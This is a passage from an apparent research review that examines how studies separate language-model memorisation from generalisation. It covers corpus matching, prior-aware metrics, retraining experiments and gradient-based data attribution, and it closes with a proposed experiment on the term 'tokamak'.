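4. If nothing in training taught the model the term, the model must have worked it out correctly from patterns.

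Suppose a model writes "enzyme" in an account of digestion. The word occurs in a huge number of documents, and the model would almost certainly still write it if it had been trained without any given thousand of them. The output doesn't depend on particular passages, so the match is no evidence of memorisation. The model did learn the word from the corpus, but if that were enough, almost everything it writes, including "the" and "of", would count as memorised.

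A standard phrase such as "a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial" looks like copying because it is long. The model probably learned the phrase as a unit, but from thousands of papers, and the match doesn't show whether it copied the surrounding sentence. A missing match doesn't always mean the model generalised, either. If the model writes "a placebo-controlled and double-blind trial of" and that exact string isn't in the corpus, a search for it finds nothing, although the model has seen nearly all of it many times.

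The name "3-bromo-5-ethyl-2-methyloctane" describes a chain of eight carbon atoms with three other groups attached at numbered positions. A chemist who has never seen the compound can write its name by following the naming rules, and a model may be able to do the same. If a model produces the name and the corpus doesn't contain it, it is reasonable to conclude that the model generalised. But if the corpus includes a chemical catalogue that lists the name, the name has a match and counts as memorised, even if the model composed it from the rules.

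An invented drug name also has no match, so it falls into the same category as the correct chemical name. A low attribution rate can therefore come from skilful composition or from frequent mistakes. Short invented names can also match by chance. If a model makes up a protein called "KRP4", a large web corpus may well contain the same four characters as a part number or a username, and the error would then count as memorised.

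Likewise, neither the 41% match rate for scientific phrases nor Li and colleagues' labelling of certain foods as memorised establishes what the model remembers.

### Recall and understanding can overlap

Both inferences also assume that a model either memorised a term or generalised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) question this with a thought experiment in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. An English speaker and a German speaker each learn a German paragraph by heart and recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from grammar and meaning, so their recitation depends less on rote memory.

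Their measure, contextual memorisation, compares a model trained on a string with one trained on everything except that string. It uses the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the string better:

$$\text{contextual memorisation}=\frac{L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>without</sub> is the lowest loss on the string that the second model reaches at any point in its training. If that loss is 0.5 and the first model's loss is 0.2, the score is 0.6. If the second model predicts the string as well as the first, the score is zero. By this standard, a model that counts correctly from 1 to 1,000 may have memorised nothing, even if the full sequence is in its training data.

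Whether frequent or rare strings appear to be memorised first can depend on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and tracked three that occurred at different frequencies. One measure counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed level. On that measure, the most frequent string was memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others followed after 10 and 12. On the contextual measure, the rarest string was memorised first. A frequent string shares more of its patterns with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it. This order varied between artificial languages. A claim that models memorise common terms more than rare ones, or the reverse, is hard to interpret unless it defines memorisation.

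### The prior-aware metric

Retraining a model for every string takes a lot of compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that takes less compute and needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. It checks whether a continuation is likely only after its own prefix (the text before it) or likely in general. In their example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name.

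For a prefix *p* and the continuation *s* that follows it in the training data, the model counts as having memorised the sequence if

$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The first condition requires the continuation to be reasonably likely. The second compares its probability after this prefix with its probability in general, *P(s)*, which is the average over prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

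$$P(s)\approx\frac{P(s\mid q_1)+P(s\mid q_2)+\dots+P(s\mid q_c)}{c}$$

Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 0.2, each after its own prefix. After random prefixes, the first name has an average probability of 0.05 and the second 0.0001. Its own prefix therefore makes the first name 4 times as likely and the second 2,000 times as likely. With a threshold of *n* = 10, only the second name counts as memorised, although the model was equally likely to write either name after its own prefix.

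The team tested the ratio on small GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text. They chose 50 passages ending in names, which ranged from "United States of America" (about 500 occurrences) to "Starlicide" (one), and retrained the model without each passage in turn. The correlation between the ratio and the effect of removing the passage was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in that effect.

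They then applied the test to larger models from the OPT and Llama families, using 5,000 random prefixes for each estimate of *P(s)*. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, with the highest rate for names of four tokens. Even among passages known to occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed, so a single occurrence doesn't prove that a model needed to memorise the text. The share that passed generally fell as models grew.

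One of the published scores for names seems too low. The continuation in "a tributary to Saginaw Bay" scored 2.9, while the one in "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored 3,358. If the model gave "Saginaw Bay" a probability of at least 0.01, the minimum for names, a ratio of 2.9 would mean that its average probability after random text was at least about 0.003 (one in 290), which is hard to believe. Either this example didn't meet the minimum or the published scores are not plain ratios.

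The threshold *n* is also open to question. Tiwari and colleagues set it for names by averaging the ratios of seven stock sentences, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", each cut in half. The second half is very likely after the first but rare elsewhere, so its ratio should be high, and a threshold based on such sentences may reject sequences that the model memorised. The team reports that the results for names stayed stable until they cut the threshold by more than half, and notes that the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

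The ratio measures how closely a continuation depends on its prefix, regardless of how many documents contain the pair, so a high ratio doesn't identify a single source either. Some of the high-scoring passages were companies' terms and conditions, which appear on many websites.

Four-token names are about as close as this research comes to single technical terms. The test would be practical for such terms because it needs neither retraining nor a table of phrase pairs like the one used to measure distributional memorisation. But the random prefixes would have to come from the same subject as the passage, to separate knowledge of the field from memory of one passage. Suppose a model gives "plasmid" a probability of 0.3 in a genetics passage and an average of 0.00003 after random web text. The ratio is 10,000, but mostly because the passage is about genetics. If the average after other genetics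 passages is 0.01, the ratio falls to 30.

Rare terms also need more prefixes. If a model assigns a term high probability after only one prefix in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 prefixes has about a 5% chance of including one. The other 95% of the time, the estimate of *P(s)* will be too low and the ratio too high.

### Completing text that is no longer there

The inference from a missing match to generalisation assumes that a search can tell whether a text was in training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text and training again. (The lead author is Ken Liu, not the Liu behind infini-gram.)

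They first trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it wrote the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

Next, they removed those sequences from the training data. They moved a 50-token window through the corpus and deleted the window if it shared *n* consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. Setting *n* to 50 removed only exact copies, while setting it to 5 removed any window with five consecutive tokens in common. They then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data.

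After exact copies were removed, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. With *n* = 5, they still completed about 1%, or roughly 1,500 sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Most of these completions have ordinary explanations. The team searched the original corpus for text similar to a random sample of them and found near-copies every time. A filter that removes only exact copies can miss a famous quotation with different punctuation, for example. The slides for the study, Liu's *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), give an example that survives even the strictest filter. A model given "Part I | Part II | Part III |" can continue with "Part IV | Part V | Part VI" because it can count in Roman numerals. The researchers found no completions they considered creative.

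They also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without showing them any long piece of it. They took passages of about 1,000 characters, written too recently for the models to have seen them, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens with random ones, and in others switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes how a tokeniser divides the words. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original exactly after fine-tuning on versions with every second token replaced, which left no two neighbouring tokens of the original together. Cutting the passage into separate pieces worked much less well, and the models mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long.

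These results make it hard to define membership of a training set by shared n-grams. If *n* is large, a text can count as absent even when the corpus contains a copy with one changed word. Almost every text counts as a member when *n* is small, since more than half of the five-word strings in everyday questions occur in RedPajama. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of *n* works well, and suggest treating groups of similar texts as the unit of membership.

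The same problem affects single terms. An exact search misses variant spellings, and the corpus may also contain a term's parts. If someone deleted every document containing a chemical name, hundreds of other names would still include its pieces. The training text may therefore have helped teach a term even when the search finds no match. Researchers could search for close spellings before calling a term unmatched, but a few changes can turn a short word into a different one. "Hypotension", for example, is only two letter changes from "hypertension". In their search for near-copies, Liu and colleagues allowed just under 20 changes per passage, which would be enough to turn almost any term into any other.

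### Text the model can't have seen

Running the same test on new text can help estimate how many matches would happen anyway. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) prompted the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half of the passages were in the model's training data, and half came from articles dated 2024, after that data ended.

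| Length of the continuation | Exact for training text | Estimated rate for new text | New text as a share of training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The model's success rate on text it never saw therefore accounts for about a quarter of its apparent memorisation of 10-token continuations. For 50-token continuations, the estimate for new text comes from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data, so the true rate may be even lower.

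The team also converts this comparison into a test for individual passages. Each passage receives a score, such as the probability of its continuation, and so does each of *N* comparable new passages. Then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of new passages that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If 9 of 999 new passages score as high as the one under test, the result is 10/1,000, or 1%. In one comparison, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089. A short string's probability must therefore be close to 1 to be evidence of memorisation. Wuhrmann and colleagues' six-token windows only had to reach a probability of 0.9 per token, or about 0.53 for the whole window, so many would probably fail a similar test.

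Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might lead the model to produce it. They also gave a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 passages in its prompt and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones. These rates are nearly equal, so they give no evidence of memorisation.

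Cooper and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for overlooking near-copies in text they treat as absent from training. That seems unfair, since near-copies are Liu and colleagues' own main explanation. The two studies mostly disagree about emphasis. Cooper and colleagues argue that exact completion is good evidence of memorisation if the model does it clearly more often than it does on new text.

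For specialist vocabulary, the natural comparison group is names coined after the training data ended, such as the names of newly approved drugs. If a model often completes the names of older drugs from a description of what they treat, but never the names of comparable new drugs, it must have learned the older names rather than composed them. The test can't work for a common word like "enzyme", because a large corpus contains every technical word that is equally common.

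### What people share with the web

Human writing provides another baseline. Aerni and colleagues measured how much of chatbots' ordinary writing appears online in strings of at least 50 characters, and ran the same search on text by people. They collected stories and explanations of everyday questions from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended.

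Almost every human text, like the chatbots' responses, shared a string of 30 characters with the web. People and models began to differ at 50 characters. The median share of matching text was zero for people in all three kinds of writing, but as high as 7.5% for models.

Human film reviews averaged over 7%, but plagiarism explains much of this. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched, and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied other websites. A human baseline can therefore be too high if nobody checks the writing for plagiarism, and a median is safer than an average.

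Longer matches also vary in how distinctive they are. GPT-4o wrote a 50-character string about how the frequency of microwaves "matches the natural f…", which appears on only a handful of web pages. A Llama model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Aerni and colleagues consider the line between common phrases and problematic copying fuzzy and subjective.

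The kind of writing also affects the baseline. Explanatory texts by models overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative ones, and the overlap reached 27% for encyclopedia articles. A study of scientific vocabulary should therefore compare the model with people who write scientific explanations.

Aerni and colleagues also asked models for news articles about events before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the coverage. But the web data was collected before the later events happened, so it could not contain quotations about them. This would lower the overlap for those events even without memorisation.

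"Deoxyribonucleic acid" has 21 characters, and almost every human text shares longer strings than that with the web. A matching term is therefore almost meaningless by itself, and researchers should compare the model's match rate with a human rate. They could ask specialists to answer the same questions as the model, then extract and filter the terms in the same way. If 95% of the model's terms and 94% of the specialists' terms match, the model's rate mostly reflects how the field writes. Specialists who write after the corpus was collected will use some newer terms, which lowers their rate, so it would help to exclude terms coined since then.

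People have also read the web, so their matches aren't pure chance. A human baseline therefore shows how much reuse is normal, but not how much would occur without exposure.

### Excluding short, standard and duplicated text

Barmina and colleagues take a different approach and tighten the definition of a match step by step. They distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text, which they test by giving it the start of a training document, from its propensity to do so when nobody is trying to extract anything. If *f<sub>p</sub>* is the rate of reproduction in ordinary use and *f<sub>c</sub>* is the rate after the start of a training document, their propensity score is

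$$\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. The table shows what share of Olmo 3's outputs contained a match under different definitions.

| What counts as a match | No prompt | Everyday sentence as prompt | Start of a training document as prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 20 tokens | 84.3% | 8.9% | 46.0% |
| At least 50 tokens | 41.4% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| At least 50 tokens, leaving out outputs that look like code | 8.7% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
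| At least 50 tokens, with fewer than ten copies in the corpus | 30.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

Raising the minimum match length removes most chance matches. Without a minimum, a reply as short as "Thank you!" can count as a complete reproduction of training text. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their 50-token minimum on comparable new text. They chose one set of sentences because Dolma 3 did not contain them whole, but one of these still shared a 49-token span with the corpus, so a lower minimum would have let in at least one accidental match.

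For matches of at least 50 tokens, the propensity score is about 0.08 with everyday sentences and 0.82 with no prompt. The high unprompted score is mostly due to code. The team inspected the 100 longest unprompted outputs with matches and found that 72 contained coding exercises or other code. Leaving out code lowers the score to 0.58.

The team describes these steps as removing short matches, then code and standard text, then duplicated text, but none of these figures excludes all three at once. The last row of the table evidently includes code again. About 82% of Olmo 3's unprompted outputs look like code, and only 8.7% of the rest, or about 1.5% of all outputs, contain a 50-token match. The 30.0% in the last row must therefore consist mostly of code.

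Duplication doesn't explain all long matches. For Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on openly licensed text, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long match whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus. The figure was 5.1% when the prompt was the start of a training document.

None of these rules works for terms without changes. A 50-token minimum would exclude every term. A rule against code would remove some of the best evidence on cryptography, where programs that store passwords use "salt" in its specialist sense. It would make more sense to ignore licences and page templates but keep code that is relevant to the subject.

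Excluding terms with ten or more copies in the corpus would remove nearly all the matched terms. It is safer to merge duplicates before counting, so that a drug leaflet reproduced on 500 websites counts as one source for the drug's name.

The propensity score would work for single terms. Suppose a model names a rare drug in 2% of its answers to ordinary medical questions, and in 38% of its continuations of training documents that go on to mention the drug. The score is 2/(2 + 38), or 0.05. This shows that the model seldom brings up the name without a strong cue, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the name from one document or hundreds.

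## Whether the matched documents caused the word

To find out whether a model learned a drug's name from one document or from hundreds, researchers would have to change those documents and retrain the model. Retraining is expensive, so many researchers instead check whether models do better with names that occur more often in the corpus, which shows only a correlation.

### Counting names in the corpus

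Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did this for two Olmo 3 models in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used infini-gram to count the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the models' 7.4 trillion training tokens. From 5,000 names of each type, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common. They showed the models two names at a time and asked which was more popular. The table gives rank correlations with the corpus count, averaged over the five types.

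| Compared with the corpus count | All 2,000 names | Rare names | Common names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Choices of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Views of the name's Wikipedia page | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The figures for all names are high partly because the team left out the middle of the range. A measure that put every common name above every rare one, but ordered names randomly within each group, would still have a correlation of 0.75. The correlations within each group are much lower. Most specialist terms are rare, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks.

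Fame is the obvious confounder, because people write more about famous things, so a famous name appears more often in the corpus, on Wikipedia and in every other source the model might have learned from. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they do Wikipedia page views. But they compare each measure only with the corpus count, and don't report the correlation between the models' choices and the page views.

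That missing figure matters. If *m* stands for the model's choices, *c* for the corpus count and *w* for page views, the correlation that remains after allowing for page views is

$$r_{mc\cdot w}=\frac{r_{mc}-r_{mw}\,r_{cw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mw}^2)(1-r_{cw}^2)}}$$

For the smaller model, *r<sub>mc</sub>* is 0.74 and *r<sub>cw</sub>* is 0.76. The remaining correlation would be about 0.45 if *r<sub>mw</sub>* were 0.7, but only about 0.20 if it were 0.9.

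Wikipedia page views can predict a model's behaviour without any corpus count. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models between the views of a name's page and the probability that a model gives that name. It also warns that an answer's popularity is confounded with how hard the question is and how plausible the answer sounds.

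Counts of medical terms have the same problem. Jia and colleagues found that models understood clinical abbreviations better when the abbreviations were more frequent, but the correlation was no stronger with frequency in a model's own training corpus than with frequency in other corpora. If frequency in training were the whole explanation, a model's own corpus should predict its answers best. The finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, because large web corpora overlap and probably rank most terms in a similar order.

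Some studies can't count terms in the model's own pretraining corpus, so they count them in other text. *When helpfulness backfires*, a study of false medical information, ranks 550 drugs by how often their generic names occur in four open corpora and uses the ranking as a proxy for how familiar models are with them. *From memorization to generalization* counts gene names and other biomedical terms in PubMed Central articles because the true pretraining counts are unknown. These proxies measure how much people write about a term, which a study of causes needs to separate from what was in the model's pretraining data.

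A model may also be able to infer what a drug does without having seen its name in training. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests whether models work out a drug's function from parts of its name, such as the "-tinib" ending. Some of the drugs it uses never occur in the training corpus of the Olmo 3 model it examines.

Checking whether the text states a particular fact is more informative than counting how often a name appears. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) checks whether the text about a drug names a given disease, names only a broader group of diseases, or mentions neither. It then reports models' accuracy separately for facts the text names and facts it doesn't. Comparing different facts about one drug would hold the drug's fame constant, although the better-known facts might still be easier to guess.

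### Replacing documents and retraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested causation directly in *Rewriting History*. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They had checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the exact order of the training text, so they could return to a checkpoint, change the next batch of documents and resume training.

Their first test used simple facts, such as Gabriel Axel's Danish citizenship. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model ranked the right answer highest, provided it also got the fact right at every later checkpoint they tested. They searched the batch just before that checkpoint for every document that mentioned both Gabriel Axel and Denmark. They replaced these with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length, then trained the smaller model on the altered batch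 for 500 steps and the larger one for 150.

These swaps replaced between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents in a batch. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact. When the team replaced every document that mentioned either name (17% to 44% of the batch), accuracy dropped to that baseline. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed.

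The documents therefore caused much of the learning, but a search for both names together missed a lot of the text that contributed. The particular pair of names also mattered. Substituting documents that stated the same kind of fact about other names had about the same effect as substituting unrelated ones.

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the team ranked documents by BM25 and by an embedding search called DPR. They then replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question.

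| Model and test | Accuracy with the original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
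| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

OpenBookQA and SciQ contain exam questions like those in MMLU, but only on science. The original models had answered all of these questions correctly, yet models retrained on the same data answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small random differences in how the processors share the work. Anyone who retrains a model once without some documents and sees one answer change can't tell whether the missing documents or chance changed it.

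The team also tried the reverse, moving relevant documents into an earlier batch. With BM25, this raised the larger model's accuracy by 20 to 48 points on questions it hadn't yet learned, and the smaller model's by 8 to 27 points.

So much knowledge survived the swaps partly because the team changed only one batch. The model had already trained for 1,000 steps or more, and earlier documents may have brought it close to the right answer. The model may also combine facts from several documents, none of which would match the question.

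The searches were imprecise too. The team had GPT-5 judge the 20 highest-ranked documents for each question (or a random 20, for the search by pairs of names). Depending on the test and the search method, only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question. For a question on what herpetologists study, BM25 returned a page about telling amphibians from reptiles, which GPT-5 judged insufficient. GPT-5 agreed only moderately with a human judge, so these percentages are approximate.

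The contributory documents in the study of foods and clothing were also chosen based on the names they mention, so they may be just as imprecise a guide to what a model learned from.

Replacing documents throughout the corpus would deal with the earlier batches, but it would make the results harder to interpret. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Kandpal and others deleted every document that linked the terms in a set of factual questions, which removed 30% of the corpus, and then trained a model from scratch. A cut that large also changes the frequency of many other words and the mix of subjects, so any fall in accuracy has several possible causes.

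### Leaving out whole publishers

Some researchers remove text by source instead. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan (not the Fan of the stopword study), Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied websites that block AI companies' crawlers. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Leaving out the blocked sites removed 8% of the tokens and made no clear difference to general knowledge. Average scores were 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them.

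The paper's abstract says that excluding major publishers harms performance in biomedicine, but the evidence comes from adding medical sites late in training, not from leaving them out from the start. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without any blocked sites and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical sites.

| Tokens in total | Test | Without medical sites | With medical sites |
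| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | PubMedQA | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 100 billion | Health and science claims | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 1.7 trillion | PubMedQA | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| 1.7 trillion | Health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |

PubMedQA is a set of questions about biomedical research papers. The 1.6-point gain in the longer run is small and has no reported margin of error, although adding news or science sites instead changed the score by only 0.2 points. Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show which documents helped or whether the model learned any new medical terms.

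Removing a publisher's website doesn't remove all of its text. Fan and colleagues took out a further 1,158 news sites and found almost no effect, which they attribute to other sites republishing the articles or reporting the same facts. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of documents with a 50-token run from the *New York Times* only from 0.35% to 0.27%. An experiment on a specialist term should therefore select documents by their content rather than their source.

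### Sharing the cost of a training run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose running several experiments in one training run to reduce the computation that retraining requires. They trained a version of OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments that together altered 1.8% of the training data. On unrelated questions, this model did nearly as well as the original OLMo 2 (55.15% correct against 55.51%).

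One experiment added texts about fictional people and things to the training data to test how often a model must see a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about these facts. Five other experiments reproduced earlier results, including Ken Liu's finding that models can complete text they never saw word for word.

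Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another. Before the full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing checkpoint on the data for each experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interference, though the method wasn't suitable for the experiment on completing unseen text. As a check, they ran the same test on standard question sets, where they expected interference, and found it. Training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points.

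Researchers could use this approach to test many technical terms in one training run. "Tokamak" and "plasma" would be a poor pair to test together, because the same documents contain both.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Gradient-based methods use the finished model to try to predict the result of retraining. For an output *q* with loss *L(q)*, the gradient ∇*L(q)* contains one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.

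Training on a document *d* moves the parameters a small step, of size *η*, in the direction that lowers the loss on *d*. The loss on *q* then changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The output's gradient is (2, 1), the document's is (3, −1), and the learning rate *η* is 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1), or 5, so training on the document lowers the loss on the output by about 0.05. A document with the gradient (−1, 2) would have no effect, because the dot product is zero.

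Influence functions add a correction for the rest of the training data, which limits how far one document can move each parameter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*:

$$\tau(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The matrix *H* records how each gradient changes as each parameter changes. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. The formula treats removing a document as a small change to the finished model, but a model trained without that document might have developed differently from early in training.

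These methods need a gradient for every document they score, which takes far more computation than a word search. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used one to score 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. The project took about 37,000 GPU hours. OLMoTrace searches a corpus of similar size in seconds, but only for exact wording.

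Matlin and colleagues found the scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 groups defined by topic and format. They then trained the model to forget text from the highest-scoring groups and compared the damage with that from forgetting random text on the same topics. On a test of social reasoning, forgetting the targeted text did 1.6 points more damage. On two science tests, which are closer to specialist vocabulary, the differences were 0.2 and −0.3 points. The method can therefore identify groups of documents that are useful for some abilities, but these results are not evidence that it can find the document behind a technical term.

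### When word search stops working

BM25 often beats gradient methods in tests of factual attribution. *DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), examines whether this is because the test questions and the correct documents share words.

The team fine-tuned models on small sets of facts, so they knew which training examples supported each answer. In an existing test called FTRACE, those examples often repeated the question's wording. For a second test, the team chose 20 answers and replaced each with the same false answer in half of its examples, such as Canada for Italy. Some models then answered "Canada" to new questions about Italian subjects, and the task was to find the examples that had taught them this. The table shows what share of these examples each method placed in its top 50 for Pythia-1B.

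| Method | FTRACE | Altered facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.305 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.120 | 0.376 |
| Plain product of gradients | 0.113 | 0.466 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.226 | 0.493 |
| LESS (another gradient method) | 0.174 | 0.500 |

BM25 goes from the best method to the worst once shared words no longer lead to the right examples. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the two tests use different data. FTRACE has ten supporting examples per fact, while the second test has about 60 on average for each altered answer, so even a perfect method couldn't fit them all in its top 50. BM25 was also still about as good as most gradient methods at ranking at least one correct example near the top.

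Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. On FTRACE, Pythia-1B still got 49% of the facts right without BM25's top examples, but only 37% without LESS's. BM25 had found far more of the examples that stated the facts, yet removing its top examples lowered accuracy less. The documents that contain a fact may therefore not be the ones a model most depends on. On the altered facts, Pythia-1B still gave the false answer 18% of the time without BM25's top examples, but only 12% of the time without LESS's.

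Gradient methods didn't always outperform BM25. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the plain product of gradients found 23% of the altered examples, while BM25 found 31%. Removing the examples selected by the gradient product also left more false answers than removing those selected by BM25.

### How low the scores can be

Yu and colleagues made the problem easier to check by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. In one task, documents described new functions that each return a constant value. Since the functions appeared nowhere else, the model could have learned those values only from these documents.

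If *N* documents teach a fact, the score is the share of them that a method ranks among its top *N*, averaged over many questions. A score of 0.35 with 50 documents per fact means that, on average, about 17 or 18 of the top 50 teach the fact.

TRAK, a gradient method, scored about 0.9 with one document per fact but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, which approximates *H*, fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and all the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. In a second task, which used invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

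BM25 did well on both tasks. The questions were worded differently from the documents, but each contained a distinctive name or set of words that BM25 could use to find the right documents. A drug name would help in the same way, but "salt" would not, because most documents that contain it are about food.

The team traced the low scores to two causes. One is that most methods average over a whole document, while the useful information may be in a few tokens. The other is the standard loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its slope with respect to *p* is −1/*p*. The alternative they recommend is the negative log-odds:

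$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{with slope}\quad-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The standard gradient is therefore (1 − *p*) times the alternative one. If the model assigns a token a probability of 0.99, the standard loss gives that token a hundredth of the weight that the alternative does. This is a serious drawback for specialist terms, because a model that has learned a drug's name well assigns its later tokens probabilities close to 1.

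Using the log-odds as the loss and averaging only a document's highest-scoring tokens raised the scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped in a retraining test on a version of FTRACE, where removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the old loss. All of these tests used fine-tuning on small collections, so the methods may do worse on a pretraining corpus with billions of documents.

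### An experiment on one term

None of these studies retrained a model to test a single specialist term, but their methods could be combined to do it. Suppose the term is "tokamak" and the control is "cyclotron", a type of particle accelerator. A good control is about as frequent as the term, splits into about as many tokens, and is about as easy for the model to predict. It should also appear in different documents. "Stellarator", the name of another fusion reactor, would be a bad choice because articles on fusion often mention both.

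The researchers would first write a few hundred new sentences in which each term is the natural next word. They would then search the corpus for every document containing either term, including variant spellings and copies on other sites. Finally, they would train three versions of the model on the same text in the same order, except for the documents they replace. Each replacement should have the same length and subject as the original but lack the term. The probabilities below are invented.

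| Documents replaced | Probability of "tokamak" | Probability of "cyclotron" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Those with "tokamak" | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Those with "cyclotron" | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The effect on "tokamak" is its own fall minus the fall in the control:

$$(0.40-0.03)-(0.35-0.34)=0.36$$

Subtracting the control's fall corrects for any general loss of skill at writing about physics. The third version checks whether the method also works in reverse. Each version needs several runs, because retraining on identical data can change the answers.

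This result would be expected, since a model that has never seen "tokamak" is unlikely to write it. A more useful test replaces only some of the documents. Suppose 1,000 documents contain the term, and a search or gradient method picks out 20 as the likely source. The researchers would replace those 20 in one training run and 20 random documents containing "tokamak" in another. If the probability of the word falls to 0.15 in the first run and 0.39 in the second, the model depends heavily on the matched passages, which would be good evidence of memorisation. If it stays near 0.39 in both, the model learned the word from many documents, and the 20 matches are no more its source than the others that contain it.

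Another version could keep the documents but replace "tokamak" with an invented word throughout. This would separate knowledge of the reactor from knowledge of its name, because the model would still learn about the reactor.

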